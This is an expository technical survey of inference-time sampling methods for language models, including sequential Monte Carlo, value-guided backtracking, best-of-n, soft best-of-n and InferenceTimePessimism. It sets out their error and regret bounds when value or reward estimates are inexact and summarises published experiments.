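Even with exact values, standard sequential Monte Carlo needs on the order of √T particles on some targets. Golowich and colleagues prove this with an example in which the base model generates fair random bits and the tilt weight doubles for each 1, so each bit of the target is 1 with probability 2/3. If A of the N particles add a 1 at some step, they receive a share 2A/(N + A) of the total weight. At the average, A = N/2, this share is exactly 2/3. But each additional particle that adds a 1 raises the share by less than the one before, so random variation in A lowers the average share below 2/3, by about 0.15/N when N is large.

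This bias is the same at every step. For T = 10,000, the target produces about 6,667 ones with a standard deviation of 47. With 100 particles, the sampler produces about 15 too few ones, and its total variation distance from the target is roughly 0.12. With ten particles, it produces about 150 too few, and the distance is close to 0.9. Step-by-step reweighting has no error here, although it builds only one answer.

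The bias arises because each particle's chance of survival depends on the weights of the others. Golowich and colleagues remove it with a rejection variant. The variant picks a random partial answer s from the current pool, draws a next step a from the base model, and keeps sa with probability V̂(sa)/(L·V̂(s)), where L is at least the largest factor by which V̂ can rise in one step. It repeats this until the next pool has N partial answers. With N = 1, the variant is the same as step-by-step reweighting.

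The rejection variant is within

(√χ²_1 + … + √χ²_T)/√N

of the target, so exact values give zero error for any N. In the example with a's and b's at T = 400, about 36,000 particles guarantee a distance of 0.1, compared with 26 million for the standard method. Each particle needs about L draws per step on average, and L is only 1.65 here. If each χ² is at most 1/T², a fixed number of particles is enough however long the answer is. If each χ² stays constant as T grows, the bound still requires N to grow like T².

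In any particle method without lookahead, N must grow with the answer length T. Such a method chooses which partial answers to keep at each length without using the scores of longer ones. Golowich and colleagues show that if V̂ may be wrong by a factor of up to e³, or about 20, and step-level coverage is 2, then log T/(4 log log T) particles are not enough for sufficiently long answers. For some target distribution, there is a set of answers with probability at least 1/2 from which the method samples with probability below T^(−1/5). This result doesn't cover VGB, because VGB can use the scores of longer partial answers when it decides whether to delete a step.

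The lower bound grows so slowly that it is about 1.3 particles for answers of a million steps and doesn't reach two until the number of steps, T, is about 200 billion. The known upper bounds for constant-factor errors grow at least linearly in T, so the theorem leaves open whether lookahead would save much computation at practical lengths.

### Experiments with backtracking

In the code for their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop VGB as soon as it reaches a complete answer. This saves time, but the theorems no longer apply. In the two-step example, stopping early returns 11 with probability 10/17 (about 0.588), which is higher than the 0.556 from step-by-step reweighting but lower than the correct 0.625. The experiments therefore test whether some backtracking helps, but they don't show whether the walk reaches the target distribution.

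They first trained value models for the task with symbols a, b and c. VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target than step-by-step reweighting, and its advantage grew with T. In another synthetic task, the true value at many positions depends on whether a count is odd or even. This is hard for neural networks to learn, but later positions reveal the answer, so the task resembles the example with delayed scores. VGB found acceptable answers in less time than step-by-step reweighting, and the gap again widened with T.

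In another test, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on the Dyck grammar, which consists of balanced brackets. The training strings had 32 brackets, 80% of them square and 20% round. They then had the model complete strings that began with 16 round brackets. Such beginnings are rare in the training data, and the model often completes them incorrectly. They trained the value model on 10,000 completions.

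The main alternatives to VGB generate several candidate blocks at a time and either keep the highest-scoring one or choose among them by rejection sampling. Rohatgi and colleagues tried blocks of 1 to 16 brackets and between 2 and 32 candidates, using up to about as many base-model calls as VGB. No setting produced answers that were both more often correct and more varied than VGB's. On 12 other unusual beginnings, VGB also came closer to the target distribution than step-by-step reweighting did, once the value model had trained for a few passes. That comparison used a simplified measure of distance because the full distribution is too large to estimate.

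A test on code used Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to write valid test cases for a randomly named Python function that appends an item to a list. Both methods checked the finished test cases exactly, so the experiment compared only how well they reproduced the target's variety. Over 20 repetitions with 1,000 valid test cases each, the error in the distribution of lengths averaged 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for step-by-step reweighting, with standard errors of 8.0 and 6.6. The methods did not differ clearly in the types of objects in the test cases or in the share of distinct ones.

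Backtracking can also help without a trained value model. In the last task Rohatgi and colleagues tested, the same model writes 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". The score is zero if the text already contains an "e". Otherwise it is α raised to the number of remaining tokens, for a constant α between 0 and 1. α has no effect on step-by-step reweighting, because it scales the score of every allowed next token equally, but in VGB it sets how often the walk deletes a token. Across a broad range of α, another language model rated VGB's sentences more coherent, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probability. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of these gains required extra computation. All the language-model tasks used small models and short answers, so they provide little evidence about answers that take thousands of steps.

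### Experiments with particle methods

Testing the bounds for sequential Monte Carlo requires a task with known values. Golowich and colleagues create one by giving the same language model two prompts. The base distribution is the model's answers to one prompt, the target is its answers to the other, and the tilt weight is the ratio of an answer's probabilities under the two prompts. Since the model can compute both probabilities for any partial answer, V* is known exactly.

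To test errors in V̂, they made the two prompts identical, both asking for a short story, and added errors to the scores. The errors favoured stories in one of 50 other styles, such as a news article, and shrank to zero by the last token. With Qwen3-0.6B, 64 tokens and 32 particles, the method's sampling error was clearly larger when V̂ implied a prefix distribution further from the true one. In a second test, they used an exact V̂ and varied the target across 50 prompts. The sampling error rose with the KL divergence between the target and the base model, which they used as a stand-in for step-level coverage because that coverage is practically impossible to compute.

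Both results agree with the theory, but the measures are indirect. Golowich and colleagues used KL divergence for the error in V̂ because their estimates of χ² varied too much. For sampling error, they compared the average log-probabilities of tokens from the method and from the target, but two quite different distributions can have the same averages. The χ² divergences also appeared far larger than the number of particles, so the theorem gave no guarantee in these tests. Sequential Monte Carlo still improved steadily from 2 to 128 particles and had a lower sampling error than best-of-n.

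For mathematics, they used a small Qwen2.5 model to write solutions and the larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to score partial solutions. They ran sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles and best-of-n with 32 samples, 100 times each on every problem in Math500, a set of 500 competition problems. Both methods returned the finished solution with the highest score. Sequential Monte Carlo was at least as accurate as best-of-n on the vast majority of problems, so its advantage did not come from large gains on a few. The pattern was similar on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

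Estimated value error did not predict accuracy on mathematics the way it had tracked sampling error. Golowich and colleagues made the scores sharper or flatter on ten Math500 problems and measured the accuracy of a random particle at the end of the run. Larger χ² divergences often came with higher accuracy. The researchers suspect that sharper scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions but also some of the correct ones.

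Such a trade-off increases the sampling error without reducing accuracy. Suppose half of the correct solutions to a problem use algebra and half use geometry, and V̂ is zero for every geometric attempt and every wrong one. The sampler then returns only correct solutions, but its total variation distance from the target is 1/2 and the χ² divergence is infinite. The experiment used only ten problems and changed only the sharpness of one scorer, so it doesn't show that less accurate value models are better in general. Golowich and colleagues conclude that a theory of accuracy on such problems should be based on whether a sampler covers some part of the target, not whether it matches the whole distribution.

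## What can no number of samples repair when the final reward is wrong?

The guarantees for guided decoding assume exact scores for finished answers. When the sampler has only an estimate r̂ of the true reward r*, two different true rewards may both be compatible with r̂. Every query returns the same reply in either case, so the sampler's output distribution is the same however many queries it makes. If the two rewards have target distributions that are far apart, the output distribution cannot be close to both.

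### Two true rewards behind one estimate

The resulting minimum error follows from a few lines of algebra, although it is not a published theorem. Suppose that r̂ may be wrong by up to δ on any answer, and that the distribution r̂ defines gives two answers, A and B, probability 1/2 each. The true reward could be r̂ + δ for A and r̂ − δ for B, or the other way round. In the first case, the target gives A probability 1/(1 + e^(−2δ/β)), and in the second it gives B that probability. The total variation distance between the two targets is

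(e^(δ/β) − e^(−δ/β)) / (e^(δ/β) + e^(−δ/β)) = tanh(δ/β)

By the triangle inequality, the sampler's distances from the two targets add up to at least tanh(δ/β), so the larger distance is at least half that. At δ = β, the targets give A probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and the larger distance is at least about 0.38 whatever the budget. A perfect sampler for r̂ is exactly this minimum distance from both targets, so no method has a smaller worst-case error on this pair.

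The minimum error can be higher when there are more answers. Suppose r̂ makes four answers equally likely, and the true reward is r̂ + δ for one of them and r̂ − δ for the other three. At δ = β, the target returns the better answer 71% of the time. Any sampler must give at least one of the four a probability of 1/4 or less. If that answer is the better one, the sampler's error is at least 0.71 − 0.25 = 0.46.

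This error is close to the largest possible for a perfect sampler of r̂'s distribution. *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (Cohen and Fausti, 2023) bounds the total variation distance between two distributions using the range of their log ratio. If r̂ is within δ of r* on every answer, that range is at most 2δ/β, and the bound becomes tanh(δ/(2β)), or 0.462 at δ = β. With enough equally likely answers, the minimum error for any sampler comes arbitrarily close to this value.

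Lowering β makes the problem worse because the same reward error changes the tilt weights more. The table uses δ = 0.1.

| β | Minimum error with two answers | Minimum error with many answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

A pass/fail checker that makes mistakes limits accuracy in a similar way. If the base model is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, the share of accepted answers that are right is

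p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example with p = 0.4, a = 0.9 and b = 0.47, where accuracy cannot exceed 56% even with millions of draws. Checking each answer many times and taking a majority vote lowers this limit, because voting removes random errors but reinforces consistent ones. 60% of wrong answers pass the checker on three calls out of four, and the other 40% pass on one call in twenty. A majority vote over many calls accepts nearly all of the first group and almost none of the second, so b rises to 0.6 and the limit falls to 50%.

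### Sampling error and regret

A sampler can be far from the target and still earn nearly as much true reward. Sampling error measures how well the sampler reproduces the whole target distribution. Regret measures how much true reward it loses relative to a comparator μ, which is any distribution over answers that we would like to compete with. For a sampler with output distribution π,

regret = E_μ[r*(y)] − E_π[r*(y)]

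Regret measures lost reward and does not include a KL penalty. If A and B have the same r̂ in the two-answer example, a sampler that chooses between them at random has regret δ compared with always returning the better one. With δ = 0.1 and β = 0.02, its sampling error is 0.50, but its regret is only 0.1. Its shortfall in the KL-regularised objective is β·log cosh(δ/β), which is also at most δ.

Conversely, a small sampling error limits regret. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a sampler within total variation distance d of the comparator has an expected reward at most d·R_max below the comparator's.

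If r̂ is within δ of r* on every answer, returning the answer with the highest r̂ has regret of at most 2δ. A small mean squared error ε_RM² over the base model's answers gives no such guarantee, because r̂ can still be far off on rare answers that the tilt makes common.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much larger the average error can become. For any distribution π over answers,

E_π|r̂(y) − r*(y)| ≤ √(C(π)·ε_RM²), where C(π) = E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

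The average-case coverage of π, written C(π), is the average under π of the ratio between the probabilities that π and the base model assign to a response. The maximum of this ratio is the sequence-level coverage. C(π) equals 1 plus the χ² divergence of π from the base model.

The inequality can be tight. In the earlier example where r̂ wrongly rewards one 20-bit string, the coverage is about 262,000 and the mean squared error is about one in a million, so the inequality allows an average error of up to 0.5. The actual average error is 0.5, because the sampler returns that string half the time.

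### A lower bound on regret

Huang and colleagues prove that some loss of this size is unavoidable. Fix a prompt and a base model, and choose any C* between 16 and C_max, the largest average-case coverage that any distribution over answers can have. For every algorithm, there are then a true reward r*, an estimate r̂ with mean squared error at most ε_RM², and a comparator with average-case coverage at most C* for which the regret is at least

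¼·√(C*·ε_RM²)

With C* = 100 and a root-mean-square error of 0.02, the bound is 0.05, or 2.5 times the error. It does not depend on the number of queries.

The regret can be greater than the reward model's root-mean-square error. Suppose the base model chooses uniformly among 100 answers and r̂ is 0.5 for all of them, but the true reward is 0.7 for one unknown answer and 0.5 for the rest. The root-mean-square error is √(0.2²/100) = 0.02, and a policy that always returns the better answer has coverage 100. However many samples a sampler draws using r̂, it returns at least one of the 100 answers with probability 1% or less. If that answer is the better one, the regret is at least 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198.

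The general proof uses the fact that the sampler's output distribution π̂ depends on r̂ and the base model but not on r*. We can therefore choose r* after seeing π̂:

r*(y) = r̂(y) + ε_RM·(μ(y) − π̂(y)) / (π_ref(y)·D)

D² = Σ_y (μ(y) − π̂(y))² / π_ref(y)

This raises the reward of answers that the comparator returns more often than the sampler and lowers the reward of the others. Dividing by D makes the mean squared error exactly ε_RM². With r̂ = 0 everywhere, the regret is ε_RM·D, so it remains to find a comparator for which D² is at least C*/16. There are two cases:

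- **The sampler's average-case coverage is above C*/8.** The comparator is the base model. D² is then the sampler's coverage minus 1, which is more than C*/8 − 1. Since C* is at least 16, this is at least C*/16.
- **The sampler's average-case coverage is at most C*/8.** The comparator mixes the base model with a distribution whose coverage is C_max, giving the latter weight √(C*/(2C_max)). The mixture's coverage is between C*/2 and C*. D² is at least half the mixture's coverage minus the sampler's, so it is at least C*/4 − C*/8 = C*/8.

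A sampler that moves far from the base model may therefore do worse than the base model itself, while one that stays close may do worse than a comparator that moves further away. Knowing r̂ is not enough to determine which case applies.

The proof as written has a gap, because Huang and colleagues define rewards to lie between 0 and R_max, but the constructed r* can be negative. Adding a constant to both rewards fixes the sign, but the values of r* may still span more than R_max. For 20 random bits, C* = 100, an error of 0.02 and a sampler that copies the base model, the construction gives one string a reward of about 20. If rewards cannot exceed 1, we need another construction, such as raising the reward by 0.2 on an unknown 1% of the strings.

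*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves a related bound with all rewards between 0 and 1, although its proof chooses the base model as well as the rewards. In the simplest case, two good answers each have base probability 1/C and r̂ = 1, but one of them has a true reward of only 1 − ε_RM·√C. Depending on which answer that is, a sampler that returns one answer can have regret of at least ½·√(C·ε_RM²). With C = 100 and ε_RM = 0.02, this lower bound is 0.1.

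Di and colleagues also let the sampler submit k answers and count only the one with the highest true reward. For the same coverage and error, submitting four answers lowers their bound from 0.1 to about 0.04. This part of the bound falls in proportion to 1/√k, but a separate term for the error in r̂ on the best answer does not shrink as k grows.

Collecting more data to train the reward model may not remove the problem either. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a two-term lower bound on worst-case regret in reward learning. One term falls as the number of training examples grows, but the other, again proportional to the square root of coverage times mean squared error, remains if the class of reward models being fitted cannot represent the true reward.

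### Why sampling exactly from r̂'s distribution may be a poor choice

Huang and colleagues show that a more cautious algorithm matches their lower bound up to a constant factor. Sampling exactly from the distribution that r̂ defines may fail to do so at every β.

Suppose the base model writes 20 random bits, and 1% of the strings are good, with true reward 0.2, while all others have reward 0. The estimate r̂ is correct except on one string whose true reward is 0, which it gives a reward of 1. At large β, the sampler behaves much like the base model, and at small β it mostly returns that string. No value of β makes it return a good string more than about 9% of the time, so its regret against a comparator that always returns a good string is at least 0.18.

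The square root of coverage times mean squared error is only about 0.01 here. Drawing 500 answers and keeping the one with the highest r̂ reduces the regret to about 0.001, because the draws almost certainly include a good answer and miss the worthless one. A method can therefore earn more true reward by departing from the distribution that r̂ defines.

### What mean squared error leaves out

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of reward error, so their bounds may be conservative. Two reward models can have the same mean squared error and lead to very different losses, because the measure does not distinguish mistakes on good answers from mistakes on bad ones.

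Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, study this difference in a setting where the true rewards of the base model's answers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The estimated rewards r̂ have the same distribution but put some answers in the wrong order. Reversing the order of either the best fifth or the worst fifth of answers gives a mean squared error of 0.0027.

At β = 0.1, the formula gives an average true reward of 0.90 when r̂ is exact. If r̂ reverses the order of the worst fifth of answers, the average falls by only 0.00002, but if it reverses the order of the best fifth, the average falls to 0.85. Reducing β to 0.02 raises the average to 0.98 when r̂ is exact but lowers it to 0.82 when the best fifth is reversed, because the sampler then concentrates on the answers r̂ ranks highest, which are the worst of that fifth.

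Zhang and colleagues also calculate that, at moderate KL divergence, correctly ranking the top 10% of answers can bring the win rate against the base model close to the best possible. This result assumes that r̂ is a function of the true reward, so equally good answers always receive the same score. A learned reward model can overrate a bad answer because of its length or style, and ranking the good answers correctly among themselves does not prevent that.

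## What do the bounds mean for best-of-n?

Best-of-n draws N complete answers from the base model, scores each one and returns the one with the highest reward. It does not score partial answers, so errors in V̂ do not affect it. Its output depends on N and on how accurate the outcome reward is.

### Best-of-n with an exact reward

Even with an exact reward, best-of-n does not sample from the reward-tilted distribution. In the two-step example, the target distribution assigns 11 a probability of 0.625, while best-of-n returns it with probability 1 − (3/4)^N, which is 0.58 for three draws, 0.68 for four, and approaches 1 as N grows.

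Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, whereas the tilt weight exp(r/β) also depends on their size. Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from the base model scores no higher than y. If no two answers tie, best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)^N − (F(y) − π_ref(y))^N

because no draw may score higher than y and at least one draw must be y. Doubling every reward leaves this probability unchanged but changes the target.

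*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three answers. The base model returns them with probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.82. With ten draws, best-of-n has an average reward of 0.42 and a KL divergence of 1.23 from the base model. The tilted distribution with the same average reward has a KL divergence of 0.76. Best-of-n returns the middle answer 54% of the time, compared with 17% for the tilted distribution.

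### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most log N − (N−1)/N. To derive this, give each answer an interval of length π_ref(y) on the line from 0 to 1, in order of reward. A uniform random number then selects an answer from the base model, and the largest of N such numbers selects the answer that best-of-n returns. The largest number has density N·u^(N−1), so its KL divergence from a uniform number is

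∫ N·u^(N−1) · log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N + (N−1)·(−1/N)

where −1/N is the average of log u under that density. Replacing a number with the answer whose interval contains it discards information, which cannot increase a KL divergence.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which earlier papers treated as exact, can be far above the true KL divergence. If p is the base probability of the top answer, the gap grows roughly like log(N·p) once N·p is well above 1. In the two-step example with 100 draws, the formula gives 3.6, but best-of-n almost always returns 11 and its KL divergence is log 4, or 1.39. The formula is nearly exact when N is small compared with 1/π_ref(y) for the answers that best-of-n is likely to return, as is common with long, varied answers.

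KL divergences computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats. The formula reaches 10 nats when log N is about 11, which takes about 60,000 draws. Because the formula is an upper bound, best-of-n needs at least that many draws to move 10 nats from any base model. Each further nat multiplies this minimum by about 2.7.

Best-of-n can match the target's KL divergence and still have a different distribution. In the earlier example with 100 random bits, the target has a KL divergence of 11.1 and averages 73 ones. By the formula, best-of-n needs about 180,000 draws to reach 11.1. It then averages 72 ones, so its average reward is only slightly lower, but 98% of its samples have between 70 and 75 ones, compared with only about half of the target's.

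### Soft best-of-n

Mayrink Verdun and colleagues propose a variant that does converge to the target:

1. Draw N complete answers from the base model.
2. Give each one a probability proportional to its tilt weight exp(r(y)/β).
3. Return one answer at random with these probabilities.

As β approaches zero, this becomes best-of-n. With a very large β, it returns a random draw, which is the same as sampling from the base model.

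Let π_N be the output distribution. If y is in the pool, the sampler picks it with probability τ(y) divided by the pool's total weight. The other N − 1 draws have total weight (N−1)·Z on average, and Jensen's inequality implies that using this average in the denominator can only understate the probability. This gives

π*(y)/π_N(y) ≤ 1 + (τ(y)/Z − 1)/N

Taking logarithms, averaging over the target and applying Jensen's inequality again gives

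KL(π*‖π_N) ≤ log(1 + χ²/N)

where χ² is the divergence of the target from the base model. The KL divergence therefore falls at least as fast as 1/N. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N. With 100 draws, this guarantees a KL divergence of 0.1 or less only if β is at least 0.27. At β = 0.1, the same guarantee takes about 55,000 draws.

Mayrink Verdun and colleagues also claim that the 1/N rate cannot be improved in general, but their own two-answer example contradicts this. If the base model chooses evenly between answers with weights 3 and 1, their formula gives a KL divergence of 0.125 for two draws and 0.063 for four, but direct calculation gives 0.035 and 0.008. The upper bound is still valid, but the KL divergence in this example shrinks like 1/N² because the error in each probability shrinks like 1/N.

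A separate theorem bounds the loss in average reward. If C is the sequence-level coverage and rewards lie between 0 and 1, soft best-of-n with N draws loses at most a fraction (C−1)/(C−1+N) of the target's average reward. In the two-step example with four draws, the bound is 27% and the actual loss is 22%.

### Long answers

To study the effect of answer length, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues consider answers made of T independent symbols, with a reward equal to the average reward of the symbols. They acknowledge that real language models and rewards do not work this way. Longer answers usually have rewards closer to the overall mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, a draw beats the mean by g or more with probability at most exp(−2Tg²), so best-of-n needs on the order of exp(2Tg²) draws to gain g. For g = 0.2, this is about 3,000 draws when T = 100 and 8 × 10^13 when T = 400.

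Choosing the best of several draws for each symbol avoids this growth. If each symbol is a random bit and the reward is the fraction of ones, two draws per bit raise the average reward from 0.5 to 0.75. This takes 200 bit draws for T = 100 and 800 for T = 400. But the sampler must score every symbol, which can take a lot of computation and requires a reward that makes sense for parts of an answer.

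Soft best-of-n on whole answers also needs a number of draws that grows exponentially with answer length if the tilt per symbol stays fixed. Let ρ be the average squared weight of one symbol divided by the square of its average weight. For T independent symbols, χ² is ρ^T − 1. The published theorem has (ρ − 1)^T, which can't be right because it would be about 10^−67 for the 100 random bits, and a single draw would match the target almost perfectly. The correct value is about 250 million, so the bound guarantees a KL divergence of 0.1 only with about 2.5 billion draws. Part of that number is due to looseness in the bound, but the earlier argument about selecting one of N draws shows that a total variation distance of 0.1 still takes at least 7 million.

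### Best-of-n with an approximate reward

When r̂ differs from the true reward, more draws can make the returned answer worse. Huang and colleagues prove this using the mean squared error ε_RM² of r̂ and the average-case coverage C* of a comparator. If N is at least a constant times C*·log(R_max/ε_RM), the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

R_max·C*·log(R_max/ε_RM)/N + √(N·ε_RM²)

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's. The second term bounds the effect of errors in r̂. The probability that best-of-n returns a given answer is at most N times that answer's base probability, so its average-case coverage is at most N. The earlier Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the average error on the returned answer by √(N·ε_RM²).

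The table shows both terms for C* = 10, ε_RM = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, without constants and logarithms.

| Draws N | Too few good answers, C*/N | Errors in r̂, √N·ε_RM | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1.00 |

The two terms balance when N is about (C*/ε_RM)^(2/3), which gives a regret of order (C*·ε_RM²)^(1/3). In this example, N is about 100 and the regret is about 0.1. The lower bound for all methods is proportional to √(C*·ε_RM²), which is of order 0.03 here.

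The second term reflects a real failure of best-of-n, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose 99% of the base model's answers have a true reward of 0.5 and r̂ scores them correctly. The other 1% have a true reward of 0, but r̂ scores them just above 0.5. The root-mean-square error is only 0.05. The base model's average true reward is 0.495, but best-of-n averages 0.45 with 10 draws, 0.18 with 100 and almost nothing with 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove in general that for any large enough N, there is a problem on which best-of-n has regret of order √(N·ε_RM²), up to logarithmic factors, even though C* stays nearly constant.

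Small values of N can cause a different problem, even when the reward model is exact. Suppose one answer in 40,000 has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. A comparator that returns a good answer 1% of the time has an average-case coverage of only about 5. But 100 draws contain a good answer with probability at most 0.25%, so best-of-n has regret of at least 0.0075. If good answers are made rarer as N grows, the regret is of order 1/N for every N.

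For every N, then, there is a problem on which the regret is at least of order max(1/N, √N·ε_RM). This bound is smallest at N = ε_RM^(−2/3), where both terms equal ε_RM^(2/3). Huang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n can miss the best achievable regret, which is of order ε_RM when coverage is constant. If ε_RM = 0.001, the bound for best-of-n is 0.01 and the best achievable regret is 0.001, ignoring constants. The problem in their theorem depends on N, so the theorem rules out any rule that sets N from coverage and error alone. It does not show that every N fails on the same problem.

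Best-of-n does better against comparators with bounded sequence-level coverage C. With N of order C·log(R_max/ε_RM), its regret is of order √(C·ε_RM²), up to a logarithmic factor. On tasks with right and wrong answers, if the base model is right with probability p and the comparator is the base model conditioned on being right, both kinds of coverage equal 1/p, so best-of-n with a well-chosen N is close to optimal.

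### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism that separates the amount of computation from the strength of the tilt. It aims for the distribution

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers that score below λ never appear, and above λ the weight grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. This distribution maximises the average of r̂ minus (β/2)·(C(π) − 1), so β sets a penalty on average-case coverage.

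The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them with r̂.
2. Find the λ for which max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β) averages 1 over these answers. Sorting the scores makes this fast.
3. Run rejection sampling on up to N more answers, with (R_max − λ)/β as the largest possible weight.
4. If the algorithm accepts none of them, return one more draw from the base model.

The earlier example with 20 random bits, where r̂ overrates one worthless string, shows the benefit. Sampling from the exponential tilt returns a good string at most 9% of the time at any β. With linear weights and β = 0.001, λ is about 0.1 and the ideal distribution returns a good string 99.9% of the time. Rejection sampling takes about 900 draws on average, whereas best-of-n with a million draws returns the worthless string 61% of the time.

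The regret guarantee comes from adding three inequalities. The comparator's average r̂ is at least its true reward minus √(C*·ε_RM²). Since π maximises the penalised objective, its average r̂ is at least the comparator's minus (β/2)·(C* − C(π)). Finally, the true reward of π is at least its average r̂ minus √(C(π)·ε_RM²). This last error is at most (β/2)·C(π) + ε_RM²/(2β), so C(π) cancels and the regret is at most

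√(C*·ε_RM²) + β·C*/2 + ε_RM²/(2β)

At the best β, which is ε_RM/√C*, this bound is 2·√(C*·ε_RM²), which matches the lower bound for all methods up to a constant. Huang and colleagues prove that the actual algorithm has the same guarantee, with larger constants, once N is of order R_max/β up to logarithms. At the same β, R_max/β is √C*·R_max/ε_RM. For C* = 10 and ε_RM = 0.01, this is about 300 draws before constants and logarithms, compared with 100 for best-of-n.

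The linear weights keep the computation low because they raise no answer's probability by more than a factor of roughly R_max/β. An exponential tilt can raise an answer's probability by a factor as large as exp(R_max/β).

Huang and colleagues also prove that any method with this kind of access needs on the order of 1/ε_RM draws to reach the best regret on every problem. With fewer draws, the regret on some problem with nearly constant coverage is of order 1/N, up to logarithms, as in the example with rare good answers. InferenceTimePessimism therefore has nearly the best dependence on ε_RM, but the theorem does not show that the factor √C* is necessary.

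For a fixed β, the guarantee holds for every larger N. Huang and colleagues therefore call the algorithm scaling-monotonic, although its reward can still fall somewhat as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level. A badly chosen β can still give poor results. In the 20-bit example with β = 0.000001, the ideal distribution puts about 76% of its probability on the worthless string.

### Does soft selection help when the reward is wrong?

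Soft best-of-n also limits how strongly selection can follow r̂. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound its KL divergence from the base model by

log( N / (1 + (N−1)·e^(−1/β)) )

for rewards between 0 and 1. However large N is, this stays below 1/β. As β approaches zero, it becomes log N, which is nearly one nat looser than the best-of-n bound above.

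Their regret bounds use calibrated rewards, which replace each score with its rank among the base model's answers, so that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They measure error by

ε_β = β · log E_ref[exp((r*(y) − r̂(y))²/β)]

where E_ref averages over the base model's answers. For large β, this is close to the mean squared error. As β approaches zero, it approaches the largest squared error on any answer, ε_0. Let C* be one divided by the base probability of the answers with the highest true reward, and let Ĉ be the same for r̂. The regret of soft best-of-n, compared with always returning a best answer, is at most

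√ε_β·(√Ĉ + √C*) + √(2·log(1 + (Ĉ−1)/N)) + β·log C*

For best-of-n, the bound replaces ε_β with ε_0 and drops the last term. The regret bound is therefore smaller for soft selection when r̂ makes large but rare errors, and smaller for best-of-n when r̂ is exact. Unlike the guarantee from Huang and colleagues, the best-of-n bound doesn't grow with N, because it uses the largest error instead of the average error.

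These comparisons are between upper bounds, which can be far above the actual regret. Suppose that Ĉ and C* are both 100, N is unlimited, and r̂ is wrong by 0.04 on one answer in a million and right on the rest. The best-of-n bound is then 0.8, and the soft bound at β = 0.01 is about 0.05. But by the argument in the previous section, the regret of best-of-n is at most 0.08 when r̂ is never wrong by more than 0.04. Soft selection can therefore improve on best-of-n by at most 0.08 here, although the bounds differ by 0.75.

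Calibration adds another difficulty, because a finite number of answers can have only approximately evenly spread scores. The more evenly the scores are spread, the rarer the top answers are and the larger Ĉ and C* become.

Aminian and colleagues also prove that the regret of best-of-n is at least γ·(1 − 1/C*)^N − min(1, N·√ε_0), where γ is the gap in true reward between the best and second-best answers. The first term reflects the chance that no draw is a best answer. Since it shrinks with N and the subtracted term grows, this bound can't show that large N is harmful.

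Their experiment gives more direct evidence. They used OLMo-2 1B to answer prompts from AttaQ, a dataset designed to provoke harmful answers, and treated another language model's harmlessness ratings as the true reward. With a weak reward model, Beaver 7B, best-of-n's answers became less harmless at large N, and soft selection reduced the decline. These changes were small, as normalised scores stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. With the stronger ArmoRM 8B, scores reached much higher values.

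### Experiments with InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues tested their algorithm on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 512 harder problems from MATH, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They generated about 20,000 answers per question and repeatedly drew smaller pools from them. The reward models were OASST (1.4 billion parameters), Gemma-RM, Llama-RM and ArmoRM, which was the largest.

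On GSM8K with OASST, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as N grew, while InferenceTimePessimism with a tuned β kept improving. The next table gives the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K relative to the base model, with standard errors. Best-of-n used 8,192 draws, and InferenceTimePessimism was allowed at most that many.

| Base model | Best-of-n, OASST | InferenceTimePessimism, OASST | Best-of-n, ArmoRM | InferenceTimePessimism, ArmoRM |
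|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 ± 1.2 | 0.3 ± 0.9 | 5.9 ± 0.9 | 4.8 ± 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 ± 2.0 | 4.2 ± 1.8 | 63.7 ± 1.8 | 53.2 ± 1.8 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 ± 1.9 | 5.2 ± 1.3 | 30.5 ± 1.4 | 29.7 ± 1.2 |

With OASST, choosing from thousands of draws was less accurate than taking a single draw for every base model. With ArmoRM, best-of-n had the higher average for all four models, though the difference was clear only for Mistral-7B. On one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues examined closely, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a right answer. In that case, best-of-n chooses correctly once N is large enough, and a penalty on coverage only makes selection more cautious than necessary.

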